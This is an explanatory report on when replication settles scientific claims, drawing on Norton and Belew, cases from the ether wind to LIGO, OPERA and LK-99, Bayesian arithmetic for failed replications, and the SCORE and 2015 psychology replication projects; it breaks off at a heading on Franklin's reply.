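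Norton calls this a textbook case, and replication did work quickly. By 1987 laboratories on several continents had found the bacterium in inflamed stomachs. But Skirrow's repeat confirmed only that the bacterium and the disease occurred together, and the *Lancet*'s accompanying editorial still treated causation as a hypothesis. The bacteria might have moved into stomachs that were already inflamed, in which case any number of laboratories could have found the same association. Better evidence came from a blinded treatment trial that began in 1986. The inflammation that Warren had described disappeared within weeks when treatment cleared the infection, but persisted for as long as seven years when the bacteria remained.

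### Trials of prayer

In 1988 Randolph Byrd reported a randomised, double-blind trial in which coronary care patients recovered better when others prayed for them. William Harris and colleagues reported a similar result in 1999. Few sceptics changed their minds. Norton argues that for them an experimental condition was missing, because they saw no reason to expect supernatural help to affect recovery rates. Some religious researchers agreed. A Catholic, a Protestant and a Jew planned such a trial together but abandoned it as unsound, partly because they had no basis for predicting how the effect should vary with the amount or form of prayer.

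Leonard Leibovici made a similar point with a spoof in the *British Medical Journal* in 2001. He took records of patients who had had blood infections between 1990 and 1996, randomly chose half, and had someone pray for them in 2000. Those patients had had shorter fevers and hospital stays than the others, years before the prayer. Leibovici later explained that if a claim's probability is tiny before a trial, the result will hardly change it, so nobody should run the trial.

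The arithmetic mostly supports him. Suppose the chance that prayer works is one in a million, and that a trial has 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16, so one success raises them to only 16 in a million. Five independent successes would multiply them by about a million and make the claim roughly as likely as not. Replication could overcome this much doubt, provided the trials had no flaw in common. But suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that some shared flaw makes all of them come out positive. After five successes, the flaw would be about 3,000 times as likely as the effect. More trials of the same design would only widen that gap, so an extraordinary claim needs replications that differ from one another.

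Norton's example is weaker than his table implies, because the real record was mixed. A survey in 2000 found that Byrd's and Harris's trials were the only positive ones among five. A review of ten trials in 2009 judged the results equivocal and recommended against further trials. A sceptic could reject the claim on those grounds without taking any view about the supernatural.

### Miller's ether wind

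Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether. If so, the earth's motion should create an ether wind, just as a moving car creates a headwind. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for it by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along perpendicular paths, and recombining them to make a pattern of bright and dark fringes. For a path of length *D*, an earth moving through the ether at speed *v*, and light moving at speed *c*, turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should shift the pattern by 2*Dv*²/*c*². The path was about 11 metres, or 20 million wavelengths, and the earth orbits at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the shift should have been

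2 × 20,000,000 × (1/10,000)² = 0.4 of a fringe.

Michelson and Morley saw less than a twentieth of the shift they expected from the Earth's motion through the ether. Franklin (2004), in *Doing Much About Nothing*, a study of null results in physics, notes that the expected shift equalled about 20 divisions on their instrument's screw, which they read to a tenth of a division. They could hardly have missed it. Their null result became an important support for Einstein's theory of special relativity, under which nobody can detect absolute motion of this kind.

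In December 1925 Dayton Miller, the president of the American Physical Society and a former collaborator of Morley's, told the society that he had found an ether wind of 10 kilometres per second. His apparatus included parts of the 1887 original and had a path three times as long. He had moved it up Mount Wilson in California in case a basement in Cleveland was sheltered from the wind. By the formula above, a wind of that speed would shift the pattern by about 0.13 of a fringe, and he claimed to measure to about a hundredth of a fringe.

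Einstein replied in a Berlin newspaper that Miller's results were irregular and probably came from an undiscovered error, and that another physicist had found no ether wind at high altitude. Hans Thirring pointed out that the wind's direction should swing around the compass once a day as the earth turned, but about 95% of Miller's observations pointed to the north-west. Einstein privately suspected temperature, since a change of a tenth of a degree in the air along the light's path could produce an effect of this size. Miller replied that he had controlled for it. Robert Shankland and colleagues did not re-analyse Miller's data until 1955, when they found that his positive results correlated with temperature variations in the apparatus.

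For nearly thirty years, physicists went on using relativity without a confirmed explanation for Miller's careful contrary result. This was reasonable mainly because Thirring based his objection on Miller's own data and other experiments disagreed with Miller's. Relying on the theory alone to set the result aside would have been riskier, since that reasoning could protect a false theory from any experiment.

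### Two detectors and a single event

Physicists often build replication into the experiment when the equipment is too expensive for a second laboratory to copy. The Large Hadron Collider was the only machine that could have produced the Higgs boson in sufficient numbers, so physicists built two large detectors on it, ATLAS and CMS, with different designs and separate teams. In July 2012 both teams announced a new particle at about the same mass. The result was therefore unlikely to come from a fault in one detector or one team's analysis, though both teams relied on the same collider and much of the same theory.

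The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) has two sites about 3,000 kilometres apart, at Hanford in Washington and Livingston in Louisiana. Each compares the lengths of two perpendicular 4-kilometre arms. A gravitational wave, a ripple in space that Einstein predicted in 1916, lengthens one arm and shortens the other. On 14 September 2015 both sites recorded the same brief signal, which changed the arm lengths by about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton and matched the prediction for two merging black holes. The LIGO team had good reason to be careful, because no one could repeat the merger and Joseph Weber's earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had not held up.

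Abbott and colleagues (2016), in *Observation of Gravitational Waves from a Binary Black Hole Merger*, estimated how often noise alone would produce matching signals at both sites by shifting one site's data in time. A gravitational wave takes at most 10 milliseconds to travel between the sites, so any match between data shifted by much more than that must be a coincidence. Repeating the shift about ten million times turned 16 days of observation into the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise, none of which contained a match as strong as the real one. Because the team had sorted events into three classes, they divided this span by three and put the false alarm rate at less than one in 203,000 years. A search that did not assume any particular wave shape also found the signal, with a false alarm rate of less than one in 22,500 years.

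This method works only if the noise at the two sites is independent, because shifting the data removes from the calculation any disturbance that affects both sites at once. The team therefore tested how the detectors responded to magnetic fields, radio waves, sound and vibration, and checked the sensors that record them. No disturbance in that second could explain more than 6% of the signal.

The LIGO and Virgo collaborations published their detection of gravitational waves in February 2016, and most physicists accepted it without waiting for a second event. But the collaborations did not claim a weaker candidate from the same weeks as a detection, because noise would produce one like it about every 2.3 years.

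The strongest challenge was to the assumption about noise. In *On the time lags of the LIGO signals*, Creswell, von Hausegger and colleagues (2017) subtracted the theoretical signal from LIGO's public data and reported that what was left at the two sites was correlated at the same time lag as the signal. Other researchers reran the calculation in *Investigating the noise residuals around the gravitational wave event GW150914* (2018), subtracting the best-fitting signal instead of the one LIGO had used to illustrate its paper, and found no significant correlation. The LIGO and Virgo teams reached the same conclusion in *A guide to LIGO-Virgo detector noise and extraction of transient gravitational-wave signals* (2019). The critics still disagreed, arguing in *Noise residuals for GW150914 using maximum likelihood and numerical relativity templates* (2019) that the noise is too irregular for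 such estimates to be reliable.

These were tests of reproducibility and robustness, since everyone used the same fifth of a second of data. By then the argument mattered less to whether gravitational waves had been detected, because the detectors had recorded more events. According to *Looking for ancillary signals around GW150914* (2019), another outside group had also searched all of LIGO's first run and found nothing beyond the reported signals. In August 2017 the detectors recorded two merging neutron stars, and about two seconds later satellites detected a burst of gamma rays from them, which no fault in LIGO could have caused. The catalogue *GWTC-5.0* (2026) lists 390 candidates that are more likely than not to be real.

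Scientists have relaxed their demand for independent confirmation as the evidence has grown. The loudest gravitational-wave signal in the previous catalogue, *GWTC-4.0* (2025), came from a single detector in August 2023. A signal at one site would have been very hard to credit in 2015, but by 2023 astronomers could judge it against what they knew about how merger signals look and roughly how common mergers are.

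### OPERA and LK-99

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN near Geneva to its detector in Italy faster than light. It measured them arriving about 60 nanoseconds early on a trip that takes light 2.4 milliseconds. The claim conflicted with relativity and with observations of an exploding star, supernova 1987A. At the speed OPERA reported, the star's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light, but they arrived only hours before it. The comparison was imperfect because those neutrinos had much less energy than OPERA's.

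OPERA repeated the measurement within two months. Critics had suspected that the long pulses in which CERN sent the neutrinos caused the result, so CERN sent very short ones, and the neutrinos again arrived early. This ruled out the pulses as an explanation. In February 2012 the collaboration disclosed that a badly connected optical cable had delayed the time signal, so that OPERA's clock stamped each arrival too early. In March ICARUS, a second detector in the same underground laboratory that did not depend on that connection, measured a speed consistent with that of light (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*). OPERA's later run gave the same result (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*). The first repeat, by the original team with the original clock, had made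 the error look more convincing.

In July 2023 a Korean team claimed that LK-99, a copper-doped compound of lead and phosphate, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but the known ones need very low temperatures or very high pressure. Within weeks, laboratories in several countries made their own samples.

Some of the teams that tried to reproduce LK-99 saw what the Korean team had seen. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, found a similar sharp drop in resistance, but it never reached zero. They traced the drop to copper sulphide, an impurity left by the recipe, which changes its crystal structure at about 385 kelvin (112 °C). In September another team reported, in *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023),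 that washing out the impurity left a semiconductor. In November, *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) described a more complete test. Its team reproduced the anomalies by following the published recipe closely, then found them in pure copper sulphide but not in LK-99 made without it, which barely conducted.

The measurements replicated, but the claim was false. Laboratories that had only copied the recipe and reported the same drop would have seemed to confirm it.

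### Norton's conclusion and Belew's reply

Norton denies that a universal rule of replication exists. Such a rule would have to define when two experiments count as the same and how many failures outweigh how many successes. The hardest problem is that scientists have reasonably set aside both successful and failed repeats. A rule would need to state in advance when it applies, and Norton thinks only the facts of each case can settle that. He thinks replication is usually a good guide, but only because the facts are usually favourable.

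Belew (2025), in *Replication is an epistemic principle in material theory of induction*, accepts that replication is not a rule of logic but argues that Norton judges it by the wrong standard. Scientists use replication to find out which background facts they can rely on, including those Norton uses to judge repeated experiments. European doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin since 1958 because it kept lowering blood sugar, without needing to know how it works, and researchers still debate its exact molecular target. By the same standard, Belew argues, scientists should have taken homeopathy seriously even without an active ingredient if careful trials had repeatedly shown an effect beyond placebo, but the trials did not show this.

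Belew also argues that Einstein's temperature explanation of Miller's result was only a conjecture until Shankland's team confirmed it by replicating the experiment. This is doubtful. Shankland's paper was a new analysis of Miller's old observations, as its title indicates, so it tested robustness rather than replicability. Einstein's suspicion also had a specific basis, since Michelson had calculated in 1881 that a temperature difference of a hundredth of a degree between the arms of his instrument would shift the fringes three times as much as the ether wind he was looking for.

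The metformin example weakens Norton's argument less than Belew supposes. Norton's experimental conditions require only some possibility that a treatment could work, and an active chemical has that possibility even if nobody knows how it acts. But Belew is right that Norton takes the background facts too much for granted. Astronomers could credit a one-detector signal in 2023 because they had learned from repeated detections what to expect. Belew gives the example of computer prediction of protein structures. Once laboratory measurements had confirmed the predictions for many proteins, researchers could reasonably trust the method on a protein nobody had measured.

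Norton's denial of a universal rule therefore still holds, as does Belew's claim that replication is a main source of the knowledge that lets scientists waive replication. But Belew's maxim that more replication is better should be qualified by Belew's own distinction between exact repeats and tests by a different method, because OPERA's first repeat raised confidence when it should not have.

### When nobody can repeat the work

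When a one-off event leaves traces in more than one instrument, scientists ask for agreement between the instruments instead of a second event. They can also measure how often noise produces a false match and release the data for others to analyse, as the LIGO team did. None of these checks protects against a mistake common to all the instruments.

A single specimen can be enough when background facts strongly support the claim. Marie Curie had one sample of radium chloride when she inferred that all radium chloride would form crystals like those of barium chloride. Norton defends her inference because mineralogists already knew that a substance generally has one characteristic crystal form and that chemically similar substances tend to share it. Belew replies that Curie could not have known these patterns held for radium until others examined more samples. Both may be right, since a scientist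 can have good reason to credit a claim that still relies on an untested assumption.

When patients are rare, researchers pool cases from many hospitals or compare treated patients with records of untreated ones. Since 1997, American law has allowed the drug regulator to rely on one good trial backed by other confirming evidence. Doctors can sometimes repeat a test within one person. Warren describes how his wife twice developed severe stomach pain when she took anti-inflammatory drugs and recovered when she stopped. After Marshall treated her for *Helicobacter*, she could take the drugs. The repetition made coincidence less likely, but this method works only for conditions that come and go, and doctors cannot tell from one patient how others will respond.

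Historical data cannot be collected again, so researchers rerun the analysis, try different methods, or look for an independent set of records from the same period. Shankland's team could explain Miller's result after his death because his observations had survived in enough detail. But re-analysis can find only errors that leave a mark in the records, so nobody could have found OPERA's loose cable by re-analysing its arrival times alone.

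## What a failed replication shows, in numbers

A loose cable explained OPERA's early neutrinos, and copper sulphide explained the drop in LK-99's resistance. Most failed replications in psychology, economics or medicine have no such explanation. A second team tests a published claim on new people and finds no clear effect. Readers then have to decide how much less to believe the original study. They can at least put rough numbers on some of the background facts that Norton would tell them to consider, such as how plausible the claim was beforehand and how likely the replication was to detect the effect if it existed.

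### Updating on one failure

Suppose that before the replication a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, which means odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives

odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim is false.

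A replication succeeds here if it finds a statistically significant effect in the original direction, on a two-sided test at the 5% level. If no effect exists, chance still produces a significant result 5% of the time, but half of those results point the wrong way. Replications of a false claim therefore succeed 2.5% of the time and fail 97.5% of the time. If the replication has 90% power, it fails 10% of the time when the claim is true. The likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.10 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.103. If the claim had even odds of being true beforehand, a failure lowers them to about 0.103 to 1, a probability of about 9%.

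That calculation depends on the size of the true effect. Researchers usually work out power for the effect that the original study reported. If the true effect is only a little over half as large, a replication planned for 90% power has about 40%. A true claim then fails to replicate 60% of the time and a false one 97.5% of the time, a ratio of about 0.615, so the probability that the claim is true falls only from 50% to 38%.

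Replications also go wrong. Suppose one in five is botched, perhaps because the equipment was faulty or the participants misunderstood the task, and finds no effect whether or not the claim is true. The rest have 90% power. A true claim then fails to replicate with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.28, and a false one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.98. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.286, so a failed replication lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 22%.

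A reader's initial confidence in the finding matters as much as the quality of the replication, as the same three cases show for readers who began at 10% or 90%.

| Replication | Starting at 10% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% power | 1% | 9% | 48% |
| 40% power, because the true effect is smaller | 6% | 38% | 85% |
| 90% power, but one in five botched | 3% | 22% | 72% |

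A reader who was 90% sure of a claim can thus see a good replication fail and still think the claim about as likely to be true as false. Forecasts can inform the starting estimate. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), two groups of human forecasters had success rates of 76% and 78%, on their best measures, in predicting which SCORE claims would replicate. Three automated systems did not predict the outcomes consistently.

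A successful replication usually moves the odds that a claim is true further than a failed one does. A success multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.025 = 36 at 90% power and by 16 at 40% power, so even a low-powered replication that succeeds raises a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 94%. This arithmetic assumes that the two studies share no flaw, which was badly wrong for the copies of LK-99.

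### One pair of studies, several criteria

So far this report has treated replications as either succeeding or failing, but researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Suppose an original study of 80 people finds a correlation of *r* = 0.25 between two measurements, and a replication with 300 people finds *r* = 0.10. The sample sizes are invented, but the correlations are the medians that SCORE found. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measurement that the other accounts for, which is about 6% in the original study and 1% in the replication.

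Researchers usually compare correlations by converting them to Fisher's *z*, ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)]. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3) for a sample of *n* people. The original study has *z* = 0.255 with a standard error of 0.114, and the replication has *z* = 0.100 with a standard error of 0.058. The table gives the results on five criteria, converted back to correlations. Its last column gives the share of papers that passed each criterion in SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

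| Criterion | Question | This pair | Result | SCORE papers passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance in the original direction | Would the replication's result be surprising if there were no effect? | *p* ≈ 0.08 | Fail | 49% |
| Original effect inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | Is the replication compatible with the exact figure first reported? | Interval −0.01 to 0.21 | Fail | 29% |
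| Replication effect inside the 95% prediction interval | Do the two studies differ by more than chance would explain? | Interval 0.005 to 0.47 | Pass | 51% |
| Small telescopes | Is the effect too small for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting it? | Not significantly below 0.17 | Pass | 69% |
| Meta-analysis | Do the two studies together show an effect? | Combined *r* = 0.13, *p* ≈ 0.01 | Pass | 75% |

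The replication fails the significance test because its *z* is 1.73 standard errors from zero, and it needed to be 1.96. The test uses only the direction of the effect from the original study. A replication that found the same *r* = 0.10 in 400 people would have passed.

The confidence-interval criterion treats the original figure as exact. But a sample of 80 people gives only a rough estimate of a correlation, and the original study's interval runs from 0.03 to 0.45. The replication's 0.10 falls inside that interval, so the pair passes if one swaps the roles of the two studies.

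A prediction interval allows for chance error in both studies. The combined standard error is √(0.114² + 0.058²) = 0.128, and 0.255 ± 1.96 × 0.128 gives a range of correlations from 0.005 to 0.47. Almost any positive result up to 0.47 would have passed, so the pass reflects the original's imprecision more than its agreement with the replication.

Uri Simonsohn's *Small telescopes* (2015) introduced a test for cases like this one. If an astronomer reports a planet and a much larger telescope shows nothing that the astronomer's small one could have detected, the original sighting loses its value as evidence, even if some fainter object is there. Under the test, a replication fails if its effect is significantly smaller than the effect the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. For an original study of 80 people, that is about *r* = 0.17. The replication's effect here is 1.26 standard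 errors below that value, a one-sided *p* of about 0.10, so it does not fail. SCORE counted such a result as a success. *Performing Small-Telescopes Analysis by Resampling* describes a stricter version that also requires the replication to be significant, under which this result is mixed.

The meta-analysis averages the two *z* values, weighting each by *n* − 3, which gives (77 × 0.255 + 297 × 0.100) ÷ 374 = 0.132, with a standard error of 0.052. This criterion is lenient because the average includes the original result, which was already significant. The pair would have passed even if the replication had found a correlation of only 0.062, which on its own would have a *p* of about 0.29.

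Other criteria do not settle whether the original result replicated. SCORE also used a replication Bayes factor, which compares how well the new data fit an effect like the original with how well they fit no effect. Under a normal approximation, the data from this replication fit both almost equally well. Whether the pair "replicated" depends on the criterion, because the criteria test different things, so a reader needs to know which one was used to calculate a headline replication rate.

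### The SCORE replications

The SCORE study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, tested 274 claims from 164 papers. When each paper is counted once, however many of its claims were tested, 49.3% replicated on the significance criterion. Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with a different pattern from the original. If an effect does not exist, chance would produce a significant reversal in only 2.5% of tests, so chance probably does not explain all of those results. Some effects may differ between populations or periods.

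Effects were smaller in the replications for about 80% of papers, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The replication rate was 28.6% under the strictest of the thirteen criteria, which required the original effect to lie inside the replication's interval, and 74.8% under the most lenient, meta-analysis. The invented pair above fails the strictest criterion but passes the most lenient.

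Tyner and colleagues give several reasons not to read these figures as the share of published claims that are true, including how papers entered the study. The team drew 1,500 eligible papers from a random sample, but replication teams started work on only 198 and finished 164. Which ones they started depended on cost, time and the expertise available. Psychology made up about 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed ones. Nobody knows whether expensive studies are more or less replicable than cheap ones. The sample also left out qualitative work and papers that claimed to find no effect.

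They also replicated only positive results. Studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to reach significance than studies that underestimate it, so a group of significant results contains too many overestimates, and on average their effects will shrink when someone tests them again. To see how strong this selection was, the team recorded every relevant outcome in 200 papers and found that 2,747 of 3,066 (89.6%) were significant. Replicating only positive results would produce some shrinkage even if nobody did anything wrong, and journals' preference for significant results adds to it.

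Their third caution is about power. Most replications had good power to detect even an effect three quarters of the reported size, but power falls quickly below that. If the true effect is 0.4 times the reported one, which is the ratio of the two medians, the median replication's power drops from 99.6% to about 45%. A reader who gave the claim a 50% chance before a replication failed would then give it less than 1% if the only possibilities were the reported effect and no effect, but about 36% if they were the smaller effect and no effect.

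Effects shrank much less in replications that used existing data sets than in those that collected new data. In the first group, the median correlation fell from 0.13 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, and in the second it fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The original effects were smaller in the first group, so they had less room to fall. The two groups had similar success rates when judged by statistical significance, which measures something different from the change in effect size.

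To guard against unfair failures, the team had independent reviewers, and an original author where one agreed to take part, comment on each design before the work began. The replicators also registered their analysis plans in advance. Tyner and colleagues still warn that a replication can miss a real effect by chance, differ from the original in some way that matters, or contain a mistake of its own.

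### The psychology project of 2015

SCORE's results resemble those of a smaller project that did much to start the argument. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported on 100 replications of studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. (The title uses "reproducibility" for what this report calls replicability.) Of the original studies, 97 had claimed a positive result. The replications had an average power of 92% to detect the reported effects, so about 89 of the 97 should have succeeded if every effect had been real and accurately estimated. Only 35 did. The mean correlation fell from 0.403 in the original studies to 0.197 in the replications.

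As with SCORE, the replication rate depended on the criterion. It was 36% when the replication had to be statistically significant, 47% when the original effect had to lie inside the replication's confidence interval, and 68% when the team combined each original result with its replication in a meta-analysis.

The number of real effects implied by the 35 successes depends heavily on the replications' power. If real effects had the reported size and the replications had 92% power, about 36 of the 97 effects were real, because 92% of 36 plus 2.5% of the other 61, which would succeed by chance, is about 35. If the real effects were about half as large as reported, power was closer to 40%, and the same count would imply about 87 real effects. So we can't tell from this count alone whether most claims in the literature are false or most are true but exaggerated.

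The *p* values of the failed replications were spread widely between 0.05 and 1, with only a slight excess of low ones. If most of these replications had narrowly missed real effects, the values should have bunched towards 0.05. The spread is closer to what one would see if many of the effects did not exist. The true figure is probably between 36 and 87, but this evidence is too rough to narrow that range.

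The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the experience of either team. Of the original studies with *p* below 0.001, 63% replicated by the significance criterion, against 26% of those with *p* between 0.02 and 0.04 and 18% of those above 0.04. The invented original, with 80 people and *r* = 0.25, has a *p* of about 0.025, which puts it in the middle group. Someone reading such a study in 2008 should probably have started with confidence well below 90%. Cognitive psychology had a higher replication rate than social psychology, 50% against 25%, partly because its original effects were stronger.

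### The dispute over what the 2015 project showed

In March 2016 *Science*, which had published the project's results, printed *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, a critique by Gilbert, King and two colleagues at Harvard and the University of Virginia. They argued that the project had made mistakes about error, power and bias, and that the data were consistent with psychology being highly replicable.

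The critics objected that the expected success rate allowed only for sampling error, although many of the replications had also changed the population or procedure. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. To estimate how much such changes matter, the critics used data from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories had repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result as if it were an original and found that the other laboratories' results fell inside its confidence interval 65.5% of the time. At that rate, more than 34 of the 100 replications should have failed even if every original claim had been true.

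They argued that the project had low power because it tried each study only once. Many Labs reported an 85% success rate when it pooled its 35 or 36 attempts at each study, but only 195 (34%) of its 574 individual replications found an effect inside the original published study's interval. Testing each study once would therefore have made the success rate look much lower.

Before each replication, the project had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the plan, and the critics used the answers to test for bias. The replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan and 15.4% of the time when they had not. The critics took this as strong evidence that changes to the original methods had biased the replications towards failure.

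Members of the project replied in the same issue, in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016), that the critics' starting figure of 95% was wrong. It would hold only if the replication had an infinite sample, because a replication has chance error of its own. The project had already calculated an expected rate of 78.5% on its interval criterion, and the observed rate was 47.4%. The expected rate applied to 73 studies, and the observed rate among those was lower, at 41.1%. Gilbert and colleagues had also described the 47% as the share of replications inside the original studies' intervals, whereas the project had counted original effects inside the replications' intervals.

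The reply's best point is that the 2015 project's replications mostly missed in the same direction. Only 5% had intervals entirely above the original effect, and 83% found a smaller effect than the original. In Many Labs, when one laboratory fell outside another's interval, its effect was too large about as often as it was too small. Random differences between studies would not produce the 2015 project's lopsided pattern, but exaggeration in the original studies would. The members also noted that Many Labs had chosen its studies ad hoc, whereas they had tried to sample journals more representatively. Many Labs 3, a similar project, had reported only 30% success with many sites and very high power.

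The figures on endorsement are harder to interpret. Among the replications without it, 18 original authors had not responded and 11 had raised concerns, so most of the missing endorsements reflect a lack of response. Authors who doubted their own findings may also have been less willing to endorse a test of them. The project had separately rated how similar each replication was to its original, and that rating had almost no correlation with success (0.015). The original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that the critics listed, and a fourth study on the list had replicated successfully. Changes in method may still have done harm, but the gap between 59.7% and 15.4% cannot show how much. Anderson and colleagues suggested a better test, revising the disputed plans until the original authors approved and then running the studies again.

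The psychologist Daniel Lakens (2016) thought both sides had relied on a poor measure. He considered the interval criterion basically impossible to interpret because it has no reliable benchmark, and he said nobody can know how many replications should have failed by chance.

Anderson and colleagues concluded in their reply that the data allowed optimistic and pessimistic readings and that neither was yet warranted. Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, welcomed this as agreement that the project gave no grounds for pessimism. But the reply had also said that optimism was not yet warranted, and the critique's claim that the data showed no evidence of a replication crisis goes too far. The average effect in the replications was half the size of the original, and the critics' model of random error does not explain why. They were right, however,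 that a single replication reveals little about any particular claim. The Open Science Collaboration's own paper had said that the project established none of the effects as true and none as false.

### Cancer biology

Psychologists can often repeat a study with new volunteers, but in preclinical cancer research, which uses cells and animals to look for possible treatments, even setting up the repeat can be very difficult. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers but managed to repeat only 50, from 23 papers.

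Missing statistics in the papers were part of the trouble. The data needed to calculate effect sizes and power were publicly accessible for just 4 of the 193 experiments. Without them, a replicator cannot tell how many animals or cell cultures to use, and a reader cannot calculate how much weight to give a failed replication. Many of the failures described in the previous pages did come with a power figure.

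*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports results for 158 effects, of which 136 were positive and 22 were null, meaning that the original experiment had found no effect. Under the significance criterion, a replication of a null effect succeeds if it also finds no significant effect. An underpowered replication would do so almost every time, so weak replications can inflate a success rate that combines positive and null effects. The Center for Open Science, which led the project, summarises the success rate in cancer biology as about half, in line with psychology and with SCORE.

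Whether a failure rate of half is acceptable depends on what happens to the findings next. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare the field to a diagnostic test that selects treatments for trials in patients. The project's results suggest that the test currently passes many findings that do not hold up. But they argue that judging the test also requires knowing how often it rejects real effects, which the project did not measure. A stricter test could spare patients some futile trials but miss a few useful drugs.

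### When one failure is strong evidence

A failed replication is strong evidence against a claim if it would very probably have detected the smallest effect that would still make the claim true. In the invented pair, 300 people give 99% power to detect the reported correlation of 0.25 but only 41% power to detect a correlation of 0.10. Reaching 90% power would take about 165 people for the larger correlation and about 1,050 for the smaller. A failure among 300 people is therefore weak evidence against the claim that some relationship exists, but strong evidence against a correlation of 0.25, which matters if someone has built a policy on that figure.

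A large sample cannot make up for doubts about whether the replication's setup worked. If one in five replications would find nothing whether or not the effect is real, a failure lowers the probability of a claim from 50% to only about 17%, even if the other four have perfect power. The probability falls further only if the replicators show that their setup could have detected the effect, for instance by including a known effect and finding it, or if other teams independently fail to replicate the result.

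Repeated failures add to the evidence against an effect, but slowly when each study has low power. At 40% power, it takes five independent failures to provide roughly as much evidence as one failure at 90% power, since five ratios of 0.615 multiply to about 0.09. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the failures are independent, which they are not if all five teams used the same unsuitable questionnaire.

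A failed replication is weak evidence against a claim when the claim started out well supported, when the replication had low power to detect a realistic effect, or when the replicators could easily have got the procedure wrong. The original *p* value helps in judging how well supported the claim was. After a typical SCORE replication fails, an original result with *p* = 0.04 deserves much less confidence than one with *p* = 0.0001 and several supporting experiments, even if both papers reported the same effect size.

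A shrunken effect is harder to classify, because the same result can be evidence for one claim and against another. On the normal approximation, the hypothetical replication's result is about eight times as likely if there is no effect as if the true correlation is 0.25. It is also about four and a half times as likely if the true correlation is 0.10 as if there is no effect. The second ratio overstates the support for a small effect, because 0.10 was chosen after seeing the data as the value that fits them best. Still, the replication is clear evidence against the reported size and weak evidence for a small effect.

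The drop also doesn't show that the original study was a fluke. With 80 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be significant. If the true value is 0.10 and journals print only significant results, any published study of this size will report at least double the true effect. But studies of effects that don't exist would also produce a few correlations above 0.22 by chance, and those would shrink on replication too. Because shrinkage is expected in either case, it doesn't show whether the effect is real. For this pair, a careful reader would stop using 0.25 in any calculation and leave open whether the effect exists until someone tests it on a thousand people or more.

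## Whether the repeat was a fair test

A failed replication is weaker evidence if the experimenters may have botched it, but for most experiments nobody knows how often that happens. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that for a new effect there may be no neutral way to tell whether a replication was done competently. In the 1970s he had interviewed physicists who tried and failed to repeat Joseph Weber's reported detection of gravitational waves.

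### Weber's bars and the experimenter's regress

Weber, at the University of Maryland, hung aluminium cylinders about two metres long on steel wires. A passing gravitational wave should make such a bar ring at about 1,660 vibrations a second, and crystals around its waist turned the ringing into an electrical signal. The bar's own heat makes it quiver by less than the width of a proton, and a wave would hardly move it more, so Weber counted a signal only if it crossed a threshold in two bars, one in Maryland and one near Chicago, within the same half-second. Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969) gives 17 significant coincidences in three months. According to the American Physical Society's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, the following year he claimed 311 over seven months, apparently coming from the centre of the galaxy.

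Weber reported detecting gravitational waves at more than a thousand times the rate that theory predicted. Six groups looked for the waves and found none. But Weber criticised all six experiments, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

Collins called this difficulty the experimenter's regress. A good detector registers gravitational waves if they are there. To check that a detector is good, physicists need to know what it should register, but that depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the earth, which is what they built the detector to find out. A null result can therefore mean that there are no waves or that the detector is poor.

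Most experiments escape the regress because everyone agrees on what success looks like. Collins had also followed a physicist who struggled to copy a new type of laser. Franklin and Collins recount that everyone agreed the laser should work and accepted that it did once it could vaporise concrete. Physicists looking for gravitational waves had no such agreed test of whether a detector worked.

The physicists Collins interviewed judged each other's experiments partly on reputation, personality, university prestige and even nationality. He inferred that no set of scientific criteria could have settled the matter. In *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar slides on the book, Feiten points out that this does not follow, because people may use gossip even when better criteria are available. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins attributes the end of the dispute largely to the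 physicist Richard Garwin, who stated flatly in print that Weber was wrong while others were still hedging.

### Franklin's reply

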